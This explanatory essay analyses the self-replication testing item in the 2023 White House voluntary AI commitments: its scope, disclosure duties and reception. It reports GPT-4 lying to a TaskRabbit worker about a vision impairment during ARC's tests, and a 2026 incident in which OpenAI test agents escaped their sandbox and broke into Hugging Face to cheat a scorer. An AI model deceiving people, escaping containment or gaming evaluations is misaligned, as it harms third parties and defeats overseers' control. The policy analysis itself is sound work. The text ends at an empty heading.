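# Self-replication and autonomy testing in the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

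## The July 2023 commitments and why self-replication was already a concern

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments on how they would develop and release AI. The first was to test new models for several kinds of danger, including "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'".

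In September 2023 the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, and the White House announced this on the 26th in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The full text appeared as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. In shortened form they are:

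Safety

1. Red-team models, with company staff and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments.

Security

3. Protect unreleased model weights against cyberattacks and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

Trust

5. Give users a way to tell when audio or visual content comes from AI, for instance through a watermark.
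6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what uses suit them.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to VOA's *AI Firms Strike Deal With White House on Safety Guidelines* (2023), but they carried no penalties. The law firm Jones Day described them as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), and O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Their success therefore depended on the companies' willingness to follow through, as The Washington Times (2023) observed on the day of the announcement. The White House presented the commitments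 as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

### What the terms mean

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. An employee who stole the file could run the model on rented servers without any of the limits the developer places on ordinary users. This is why the companies agreed in the third commitment to protect the weights of unreleased models.

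Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to bring out harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities. For example, a chemist might pose as an untrained poisoner and press a chatbot for a recipe. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a more structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Testers might give the model twenty programs with known security holes and count how many it breaks into. The two overlap in practice, and a company can run a dangerous-capability evaluation as part of red-teaming.

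Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write phishing emails. Loss of control is harm from a model acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, whether or not anyone intends harm. For example, a company might tell an AI system to keep a website running, and the system might start a copy of itself on an outside server. The copy may keep running after the company switches off the original.

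That example also involves self-replication, which means a model getting a working copy of itself running on another computer without human help. It doesn't count as self-replication when a person downloads a published model and runs it. Self-replication raises concerns about both misuse and loss of control, because a model could spread on a criminal's orders or without being told to. In either case, the developer's simplest remedies, closing the user's account or shutting the model down, may not stop the copy.

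### Testing GPT-4 for replication

Self-replicating software is much older than language models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied GPT-4 in March 2023, traces the idea in a footnote back at least to Robert Morris's self-replicating program, the Morris worm of 1988. A large language model is harder to copy than a worm because its weights fill very large files and it runs on costly hardware. To spread without help, a model must also find a machine, pay for it, install the software and keep everything running. Testers can set each of these steps as a task.

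The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation outside OpenAI, tested GPT-4 on several such tasks before the model's release. OpenAI had given ARC early access as part of a wider red-teaming effort with more than 50 experts. The tests covered replication because a system that stays in operation and has resources can achieve almost any objective better than one that lacks them, so a capable system might come to seek survival and resources even if nobody had given it those goals. OpenAI called this "power-seeking", and ARC tested one form of it, the ability to replicate and acquire resources autonomously. OpenAI described the risk as speculative, though possible with sufficiently advanced systems.

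A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the code the model wrote and returned the results. The program also let the model reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust when it ran on rented cloud servers and had a little money and access to a language model API, which lets software send requests to a model.

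On that description, a copy need not have included GPT-4's weights. The program could have started a second instance of itself that sent requests to the same model on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could still have cut it off. A model that stole its own weights and ran them elsewhere would not depend on those servers. The closest task on OpenAI's list was setting up an open-source language model on a new server, which takes similar technical work but involves no theft. ARC also had GPT-4 attempt a phishing attack on a particular person, hide its traces on the server it was using, and make high-level plans that identified the weak points in its own situation.

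Another task was to get people to do simple jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4 messaged a worker asking for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether the customer was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. This is evidence that GPT-4 could get past one obstacle by deceiving one person, which falls well short of replication. OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked the examples in the system card, and its account of the test gives no success rates for individual tasks, so readers cannot tell how close GPT-4 came to completing any of them.

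ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating autonomously, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild". From this, OpenAI concluded more cautiously that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself.

OpenAI reported the test's considerable limits alongside the result. The experiments were preliminary, and ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks at hand), though such training might have changed its performance. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI later released, which could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to what had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI said that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model. OpenAI released GPT-4 without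 that judgement, and the result applies only to the early versions ARC tested.

The exercise did show that an outside team could turn self-replication into concrete tasks and run them before a release. ARC's evaluations team, later renamed METR, also tested Anthropic's model, Claude. The list of assessments on METR's website dates the work on both models to 17 March 2023, so two of the seven July signatories had experience of such a test four months before the announcement. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), from the same team, later named the wider ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", defined it as acquiring resources, creating copies and adapting to novel challenges, and tested it with more elaborate methods.

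### Self-proliferation as a dangerous capability

In May 2023 a group of 21 researchers made a general case for tests of this kind in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper dealt with very large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or an outbreak of war between states. It divided testing into dangerous-capability evaluations, which would establish whether a model can cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which would establish whether it has a propensity to do so.

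"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicted that alignment evaluations would be harder than capability evaluations. For example, a model may say that it does not object to being shut down and still behave differently when it has a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. The paper proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it applies its abilities in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Under this rule, ARC's type of test is useful even to someone who doubts that a language model would ever try to escape, because the testers only have to find out whether it could.

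Self-proliferation is one of nine dangerous capabilities the paper lists, along with cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues described self-proliferation broadly. A model with this capability might break out of the computer system it runs on, through a technical flaw or by winning over an engineer, and might evade the developer's monitoring. It might earn money from online piecework or ransomware, spend it on cloud computing and run a large number of other AI systems. It might also find ways to copy out its own code and weights. The July commitments refer only to making copies, which is one part of this, so a company could read the self-replication item much more narrowly than these researchers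 would have.

The paper contains no new measurements of self-proliferation, and its example of work already under way is ARC's testing of GPT-4 and Claude. Shevlane and colleagues also warned about the limits of such testing. Models sometimes have abilities that nobody has yet found a way to elicit, and a model that can recognise an evaluation might behave well only while it is being tested. Good results could then give developers a false sense of security and lead them to release risky models. A badly managed test of self-proliferation might also cause actual proliferation. Shevlane and colleagues concluded that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and they called on policymakers to require external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems, which went further than the voluntary commitments of July.

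### From the May meeting to the July text

Paul Christiano of ARC and employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write that paper. Also that month, on 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House (2023) readout listed three subjects, which did not include self-replication: transparency about AI systems, the ability to evaluate and verify their safety, and their security against malicious actors. According to the White House, a second meeting followed at the companies' request and dealt with cybersecurity threats and best practices.

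In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate panel that a new regulatory agency should impose safeguards to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as reported in DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. To self-exfiltrate is to copy oneself out of the developer's systems. Altman proposed government licensing and mandatory tests, a much stronger arrangement than the voluntary commitments OpenAI joined in July.

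Accounts of how the July text came about differ in emphasis. OpenAI called it a process "coordinated by the White House", while O'Brien and Miller wrote that the administration had brokered the safeguards. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, Biden, Harris and other officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that a White House official told reporters the day before the announcement that the administration had also consulted several countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The White House later published a list of twenty.

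None of these accounts attributes the self-replication item to a particular person, company or agency. The White House named no author for any part of the commitments, and neither did OpenAI when it published the same text. Circumstantial evidence points to the developers and the researchers around them. OpenAI had arranged a replication test and reported it in March, and its chief executive had recommended such testing to the Senate in May. The commitments also resemble the GPT-4 system card in layout. In the commitments, the self-replication item comes directly after one on "system interaction and tool use", and in the card, the account of ARC's test is next to a section on interactions with other systems. The drafters may have borrowed from the card, or the similarity may only reflect the small number of people working on both subjects. Officials could equally have taken the idea from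 the published research.

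## What the text obliges companies to test and disclose, and for which models

Under commitment one, a company that makes a "major public release" of a new model must have a red-teaming programme that draws on independent experts and gives "significant attention" to five subjects, including self-replication. The company must also publish its testing procedures and, under commitment six, a report on the model that covers its safety evaluations. These duties apply only to models above a certain level of power, which the White House set differently in July and September 2023.

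### Which releases count

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. They therefore did not require OpenAI to test GPT-4 further, although ARC had tested only early versions of it for self-replication.

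The White House did not say how to measure a model's overall power. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the wording seemed to exclude narrow systems and general ones no better than GPT-4. This could matter for self-replication because a small model trained mainly to operate computers might be worse than GPT-4 at most things but better at renting a server and installing software on it. Such a model would probably fall outside the scope, even though its smaller files would make it easier to copy.

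The commitments do not define "major public release". A new chatbot that anyone can use plainly counts. It is less clear whether selling access to a few dozen chosen firms counts as a public release, or whether an update that lets an old model run code makes it a new model.

Commitment one doesn't expressly require companies to test models before release. That timing comes from the preamble, which gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and from the fact sheets that accompanied each announcement. The White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), refers to testing of the companies' AI systems "before their release" but omits the limit on which models are covered, so someone who read only the fact sheet would think the companies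 had promised to test far more models than they had.

### What the company has to test

The companies promised to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" and to give the five subjects significant attention "in designing the regime". Read literally, this is a promise about planning, so a company could study the question, decide that its model was far too weak to copy itself, and run no test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, read it more strictly when they scored the signatories, looking for red-teaming exercises that addressed every risk area on the list. The wording allows either reading, but theirs fits the purpose of the commitment better, since it is hard to see how a company could give significant attention to a danger in a testing programme that never tests for it.

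The requirement for independent experts applies to the programme as a whole, so a company could bring in outside chemists to test for weapons risks, leave self-replication to its own staff, and still keep its promise. Commitment one also doesn't specify which version of a model the outside experts should test. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that they might test the version about to be released or an earlier one that could still change in training.

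The self-replication item is a single phrase, and neither version of the commitments explains what counts as a copy. Companies could therefore run very different tests and report them all as tests for self-replication. One might count extra sessions that a model starts through its developer's API, another might give the model its weights and a rented server, and a third might require the model to steal the weights first. The item refers only to a model's "capacity" to copy itself, so companies don't have to test whether the model is inclined to.

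The word "autonomy" doesn't appear in either version. The nearest item is "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems". A company could reasonably count a test of long, unsupervised computer work under this item, because such work requires tools. But the item concerns what happens when a model connects to other systems, so a test of a single web search would also fall under it.

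Later descriptions have blurred the difference between self-replication and autonomy. Wang and colleagues' summary of commitment one lists "autonomous system control", a phrase the White House didn't use, and doesn't name self-replication. The signatories never expressly promised to test autonomy. Readers can still learn something about self-replication when companies report such tests, since a model that can't finish a long task alone is unlikely to set up a working copy of itself alone.

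### What the company has to publish

Commitment one requires companies to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures", meaning how they test. Commitment six requires a report on each significant new public release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, the model's important limitations and effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial tests of whether the model is fit to deploy.

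Companies should publish dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides for itself what is responsible. Some exception makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model got out of a secure system could help a criminal do the same. A company could usually withhold the method and still publish the outcome, for example that the model completed three tasks out of ten. But the wording doesn't distinguish methods from outcomes, so a company can withhold both.

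The exception also makes it unclear whether companies should publish the results of self-replication tests. It covers safety evaluations but doesn't limit the promise to report the results of adversarial testing, and a replication test could count as either. A company may keep the result private if it calls the test a dangerous-capability evaluation, but should publish it if it calls the same test adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

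A company that ran no replication test doesn't have to say so. If a system card doesn't mention self-replication, readers can't tell whether the company skipped the test or ran one and judged the result unsafe to publish. The law firm WilmerHale also noted, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, that the companies hadn't promised any particular level of detail.

### Bad results and broken promises

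The White House set no threshold for self-replication. If a company found that its new model could copy itself to another server in half of all attempts, it couldn't tell from the commitments whether that rate was too high. WilmerHale observed that the White House also hadn't specified a common series of tests or benchmarks, so another company's rate might not be comparable.

The result of a self-replication test wouldn't oblige the company to delay the release or add safeguards. Ee and O'Brien found no explicit link between red-teaming and the decision to deploy, not even a requirement to brief senior staff on the results first. Knowingly releasing a model able to spread by itself would be hard to reconcile with the preamble's duty to make products safe, but the preamble doesn't define "safe", and the company would decide whether its model qualified. Under commitment two, the companies agreed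 to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" with each other and with governments, but didn't promise to report any particular finding.

Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies have fulfilled their commitments, and Wang and colleagues found that the text gave no criteria for deciding this. Fist had asked in July 2023 for ways for companies to prove they had done enough.

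Davis Wright Tremaine identified the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as one possible route to enforcement. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and it has previously treated a company's failure to keep public promises as a possible violation. This route would be much more useful against a company that falsely claimed to have run a test than against one that tested badly, because the FTC would have to show that a poor test fell short of "significant attention".

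Leaving the method open was defensible in 2023. The text describes evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and ARC's work on GPT-4 was preliminary. Any test the White House had fixed that summer might soon have been too easy or irrelevant. But this doesn't explain the other omissions, because the companies could have promised, without agreeing on a method, to state whether they had tested for self-replication and what they would do if a model succeeded.

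### How the September version differs

The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It keeps the self-replication item word for word but changes which models the item covers and how easily a company can set it aside.

The September version covers a new model if it is more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under the July wording, a company that trails the leaders might never have to test a model, because it might never build the best one in the industry. The September wording requires it to test whenever it publicly releases a model more powerful than its previous best, so the self-replication item covers many more models.

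The White House also added the words "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" before the list of five subjects. This condition is sensible for some products, such as an image generator, which can't rent a server and doesn't need to be tested for that ability. For a language model the condition is circular, because the company has to decide whether self-replication is relevant to the model's capabilities before it runs the test that would reveal them.

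The reference to use case creates a different problem. A company might sell a model for answering customers' emails and conclude that self-replication is irrelevant. But if the model can also write and run code, a thief could use it for purposes the company never intended.

The September version also makes red-teaming subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. That could limit realistic replication tests in particular. A model that tries to open accounts or rent computers may have to deal with outside businesses, as GPT-4 did on TaskRabbit, and those businesses may forbid automated customers.

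Neither text states whether the September wording replaced the July wording for the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues avoided the question by scoring every company on its flagship model. They reasoned that the September text refers to each company's most advanced model, while the July text names several flagships.

### Three kinds of model

Both versions use "current" without giving a date. If it means current when the companies signed, the threshold stays at its 2023 level, and most large general-purpose models released since then would exceed it. If it means current on the day of each release, the threshold rises with every stronger model. The list of named models in the July text gives some support to a fixed date, as does Fist's use of GPT-4 to measure the scope. But the White House offered those names only as examples, and people normally use "industry frontier" for something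 that changes over time.

The table shows whether the promise to red-team applies to three kinds of model under each reading.

| New model | July text, frontier of July 2023 | July text, frontier on release day | September text, company's best at signing | September text, company's best on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest model of its day, on public release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the company has already built a stronger one |
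| A follower's model that beats the GPT-4 of 2023 but not the leader, on public release | Yes | No | Yes, if it beats the company's best of 2023 | Yes, if it is the company's best so far |
| A model for use only inside the company | No | No | No | No |

The exception in the top row comes from a difference of one word. The July text compares a new model with models that companies have "released", while the September text compares it with the best model a company has "produced". Suppose a company builds a very powerful model, keeps it for its own research, and then releases a weaker one that is still more powerful than any model on the market. Under the September text, with a moving date, the company doesn't have to red-team the weaker model. The drafters probably didn't intend this.

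Whether the July commitments cover a follower's model can depend on another company's timetable. If the leader releases something stronger a week earlier, the follower's model drops out of scope even though nothing about it has changed. This rule is a poor fit for self-replication, because once the best model can copy itself, a model that trails it by a year may soon be able to as well, and the company behind it may have weaker security. The September text closes most of this gap.

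The promise to red-team does not cover models used only internally, because they have no public release. The heading of commitment one refers to red-teaming of "models or systems" in general, but this is weak evidence of a wider duty, since the detailed promise under the heading concerns public releases and the preamble also refers to products that reach the public.

Other parts of the text do apply to internal models. Scope depends on how powerful a model is, not on whether it has been released, so an unreleased model can be covered. Commitment three then requires the company to restrict access to the model's weights and to work with them in a secure environment. These precautions might also stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside computer. However, the White House wrote the commitment to address cyberattacks and disloyal employees, and a company can fulfil it without testing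 what the model can do.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The question of internal models became a practical one in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents being tested escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' actions.

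METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, based it on six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warned that these agents made mistakes.

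OpenAI's own experiments had launched the many agents that broke into Hugging Face, so their number isn't evidence of self-replication. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. The incident is still relevant to self-replication because some of the skills are the same. To run a copy of itself elsewhere, a model would also have to get out of its test environment, reach the internet and gain control of other people's computers.

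About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI described the research model as a prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that a few staff used and that it never meant to release. Even if the commitments still applied in 2026, neither version would have required red-teaming for this model, because OpenAI didn't release the model publicly. Commitment three would have covered its weights if the model was in scope.

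That conclusion depends on OpenAI's word about its plans. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) referred to "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that the company planned to release the model and would have to red-team it. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. METR attributed this claim to OpenAI. The investigators didn't examine whether the prototype would have contributed to products indirectly, for instance by producing training data for them.

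Research models and products were not clearly separate. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI said this model belonged to the same family as its next product, Astra, but had undergone different later training.

GPT-5.6 Sol was released publicly. If the threshold is GPT-4 as it was in 2023, the commitments almost certainly covered it, and OpenAI had to run a red-teaming programme for it that gave attention to self-replication. But that duty applies to the release and doesn't govern how a company runs later tests on the same model, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the attack had fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sold to customers.

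ExploitGym was the sort of test that commitment one encourages, since cyber capabilities are among the commitment's five subjects. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The commitments contain no rule on how securely a company must hold a model during testing, although Shevlane and colleagues had warned two months before the July announcement that a badly managed test could cause the harm it was meant to detect.

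A duty tied to public release works reasonably well against misuse by customers, who can't use a model until the company gives them access. It works much less well against loss of control, because a model can cause harm as soon as the company connects it to tools, even if nobody outside the company uses it. OpenAI says its agents first gained unintended internet access through the flaw they had found on 26 May, before the evaluation and while the research models were still in training.

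## How the text ranks self-replication beside biological, cyber and societal risks

The wording of the commitments and their link to public release both fit the risk of misuse better than the risk of losing control of an AI system. In its list of dangers that companies should test for, the White House described how an AI system might help someone do biological or cyber harm, but it gave no such description for self-replication. Much of the surrounding text concerns people who might abuse or steal a model.

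### The five items compared

The White House explained some of the five subjects in commitment one more fully than others. The table shows what it wrote in July about who would act, what harm would follow and how the AI system would contribute.

| Item | Who acts | What harm follows | How the system contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Someone who wants a weapon (implied) | Development, acquisition or use of a weapon | It lowers "barriers to entry" |
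| Cyber capabilities | Someone attacking a computer system (implied) | Exploitation of security flaws | It helps to find and exploit the flaws |
| System interaction and tool use | Not stated | Not stated | It may control physical systems |
| Self-replication | The model makes the copies, but the item doesn't name anyone who wants them | Not stated | Not stated |
| Societal risks | Not stated | Bias and discrimination | Not stated |

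The biological and cyber items are about misuse. Neither mentions criminals or terrorists, but references to barriers to entry and to systems that can "aid" exploitation both imply a person trying to do harm. A company can test for this fairly directly. For example, it could give one group of volunteers a chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets in planning a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment.

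The White House didn't indicate what danger it had in mind for self-replication, so the company has to decide for itself. Suppose testers find that a model can install a copy of itself on a rented server when they tell it to. A criminal might use that ability to run thousands of copies that send phishing emails, or the model might start copying itself without being asked. The ability might also be useful, for example to a business that wants its customer-service system to start extra copies on busy days.

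The drafters addressed this kind of ambiguity in the cyber item by adding that cyber capabilities could have "useful defensive applications" and might be appropriate to include in a system. Finding such a capability therefore isn't automatically a reason for a company to remove it. The drafters wrote nothing similar about self-replication, perhaps because they saw no good use for it, or perhaps because they hadn't thought about it in the same detail.

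The White House also described two other items thinly. The "effects" of tool use could be good or bad, and the item on societal risks is the shortest of the five, at seven words against 11 for self-replication and 38 for cyber. But societal risks, unlike self-replication, come up again later in the document. In commitment six the companies promise to report on their models' effects on fairness and bias, and commitment seven is entirely about research on societal risks.

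### Misuse in the rest of the text

In the preamble, the White House gave companies a duty to assess the "biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks" of their systems. The heading of commitment one refers to "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", so self-replication must fall under "other safety areas". In the whole document, "cyber" and "cybersecurity" together appear seven times, "societal risks" seven times, "bio" or "biological" three times, and self-replication once.

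The research that companies promised to support includes work on "increasing the robustness of AI systems against misuse". Robustness means that a model keeps to its limits when a user tries to trick it, for instance by claiming to be a police officer who needs a recipe for poison. Progress on this might stop a criminal from tricking a model into spreading copies of itself. It would do much less to stop a model that copied itself during an innocent task, because nobody would have tricked it. According to OpenAI, no human directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so greater resistance to malicious users probably wouldn't have stopped them.

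Commitment three, on protecting weights, also concerns outside attackers and disloyal staff. It doesn't mention that a model might cause its own weights to escape, although the text elsewhere lists self-replication as a subject for testing. However, its stated aim of reducing the risk of "unsanctioned release" is somewhat broader, and would cover both theft and a model copying out its own weights.

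Other phrases could also cover dangers that originate in the model itself. In commitment two, the companies agreed to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities". Emergent capabilities are ones that appear as developers train larger models, without the developers aiming for them. The White House listed these capabilities separately from "attempts to circumvent safeguards", which usually come from users, so commitment two covers more than misuse. In commitment four, the companies promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses such as "unsafe behaviors", which would presumably include a model trying to avoid shutdown.

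The companies also promised research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Such research could help a developer find out whether a model was pursuing a hidden aim, but it could equally help a bank find out why a model kept rejecting loan applications from one neighbourhood. The promise is therefore weak evidence that the White House was concerned about control.

The order of the five items is even weaker evidence of their ranking. Societal risks come last, after self-replication, but few readers of commitment seven would conclude that the White House cared less about discrimination than about models copying themselves. The self-replication entry may be short because the drafters disagreed about the subject, or because they had little to describe, since the main evidence in July 2023 was ARC's preliminary work on GPT-4 and Claude. The promise of "significant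 attention" applies equally to all five subjects, so a company can't treat one as optional because its entry is short.

Biological and cyber dangers appear together in the preamble, in the heading of commitment one and at the top of its list. Societal risks appear in the preamble, in the heading and at the end of the list. This repetition is reasonable evidence that the White House most wanted readers to notice these dangers, but it doesn't show how likely or how serious officials thought self-replication was.

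### How the White House and the press presented the item

The White House also issued a fact sheet in July 2023 that was shorter than the full text of the commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet names biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the "most significant sources of AI risks" that the companies' testing would address, and adds wider effects on society, but it leaves out self-replication and tool use. This omission is better evidence of priorities than the order of the list in the full text, because officials writing a summary had to choose which dangers to keep.

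In about six minutes of remarks that afternoon, President Biden said the commitments dealt with cyber threats, national security, bias, privacy and the protection of children, and he warned that AI could disrupt jobs (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*). He didn't mention self-replication, but he also left out biological weapons, which come first in the list, so the omission is little evidence of how his staff ranked the two.

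Early news reports followed the fact sheet. *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), an Associated Press report that Fortune published before six in the morning, named biosecurity and cybersecurity as the major risks companies would test for. In the agency's fuller report later that day, *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) added that the tests would cover "more theoretical dangers" from advanced systems that could gain control of physical systems or "self-replicate". The reporters chose the word "theoretical" themselves. It was fair in that no model was known to have spread by itself, but the White House hadn't divided its list into real and theoretical dangers.

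Other outlets summed up the announcement without mentioning anything a model might do by itself. Smith's report for Agence France-Presse, *Biden secures tech safety pledges over 'enormous' AI risks* (2023), opened with companies guarding against "everything from cyber-attacks to fraud". Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) opened by describing the companies as adopting "transparency and security measures".

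Specialists often passed over the item too. Researchers at CNAS annotated the fact sheet line by line without mentioning self-replication, although Fist had consulted the full text to establish which models it covered. Ee and O'Brien also worked from the full text and identified cybersecurity and biosecurity as its priority areas. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, summarized all of commitment one as "pre-deployment AI security testing" in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

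The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, read the same list very differently. Its *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* summarised the dangerous capabilities as "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on". This puts self-replication level with the two dangers that the White House emphasised and omits the other two subjects on the list. The ranking was the Center's own, but it is compatible with the wording of commitment one.

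### Whether self-replication belonged on the list

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the White House was wrong to include self-replication. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), she said the lines on tool use and self-replication didn't sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected they came from hype about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and from a "weird fantasy world" in which such a system becomes sentient or autonomous and takes over.

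Bender was right that there was little evidence. ARC had found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, and OpenAI itself had called the wider risk speculative. But a program doesn't have to be sentient to copy itself, as the Morris worm demonstrated in 1988, and the item concerns only whether a model has the capacity to do so. Her objection to the line on tool use has held up less well, because companies now routinely sell models that browse websites and run code, and such models can cause damage that a chatbot can't.

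She also suggested that Nvidia and IBM might have been absent from the announcement partly because they weren't "playing that game" so much. Both companies signed in September 2023, with the self-replication item still in the text. The item evidently didn't stop them from signing, though their signatures don't prove that they took the danger seriously.

A broader version of Bender's complaint is that speculative dangers take attention from harms people already suffer. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that companies' recent cuts to their trust and safety teams, which handle problems such as abuse and fraud, were a reason for scepticism. A company that cuts these staff and then hires specialists in self-replication might well neglect the people its products are harming now. EPIC wanted Congress and regulators to impose enforceable rules on fairness,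 privacy and civil rights.

The text provides only limited support for this complaint. The White House used 11 words on self-replication and a whole commitment on societal risks, in which the companies also promised to empower their trust and safety teams. O'Brien and Miller noted real gaps, including jobs, market competition, the environmental impact of building models, and copyright, but cutting one line about self-replication probably would not have filled them.

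Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, offered a better explanation. She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to", because the results might affect their business models. Paying for copyrighted training data, for example, could be a large expense for every model a company builds. A test for self-replication costs little by comparison, particularly if the company expects its model to fail to replicate itself. This explanation suggests that the companies' willingness to accept the item is poor evidence of how much they worried about self-replication, though it doesn't make the item pointless.

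Supporters saw the inclusion of self-replication as progress. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* called the commitments "timely and technically well-informed" and counted self-replication among the "areas of potential catastrophe" that companies would now examine. It supported the commitments as a precedent for legally binding legislation, but noted that the companies hadn't promised to hold back a model that crossed a "red line".

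The text gives some reason to hope that regulation of self-replication would follow. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", and self-replication is on the list, so a government that wanted to replace the commitments in full would have to address it. But "substantially" means that regulations could omit a single item. In the fact sheet, the administration said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation, but it didn't mention self-replication in connection with either.

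### Whether the emphasis on misuse left out loss of control

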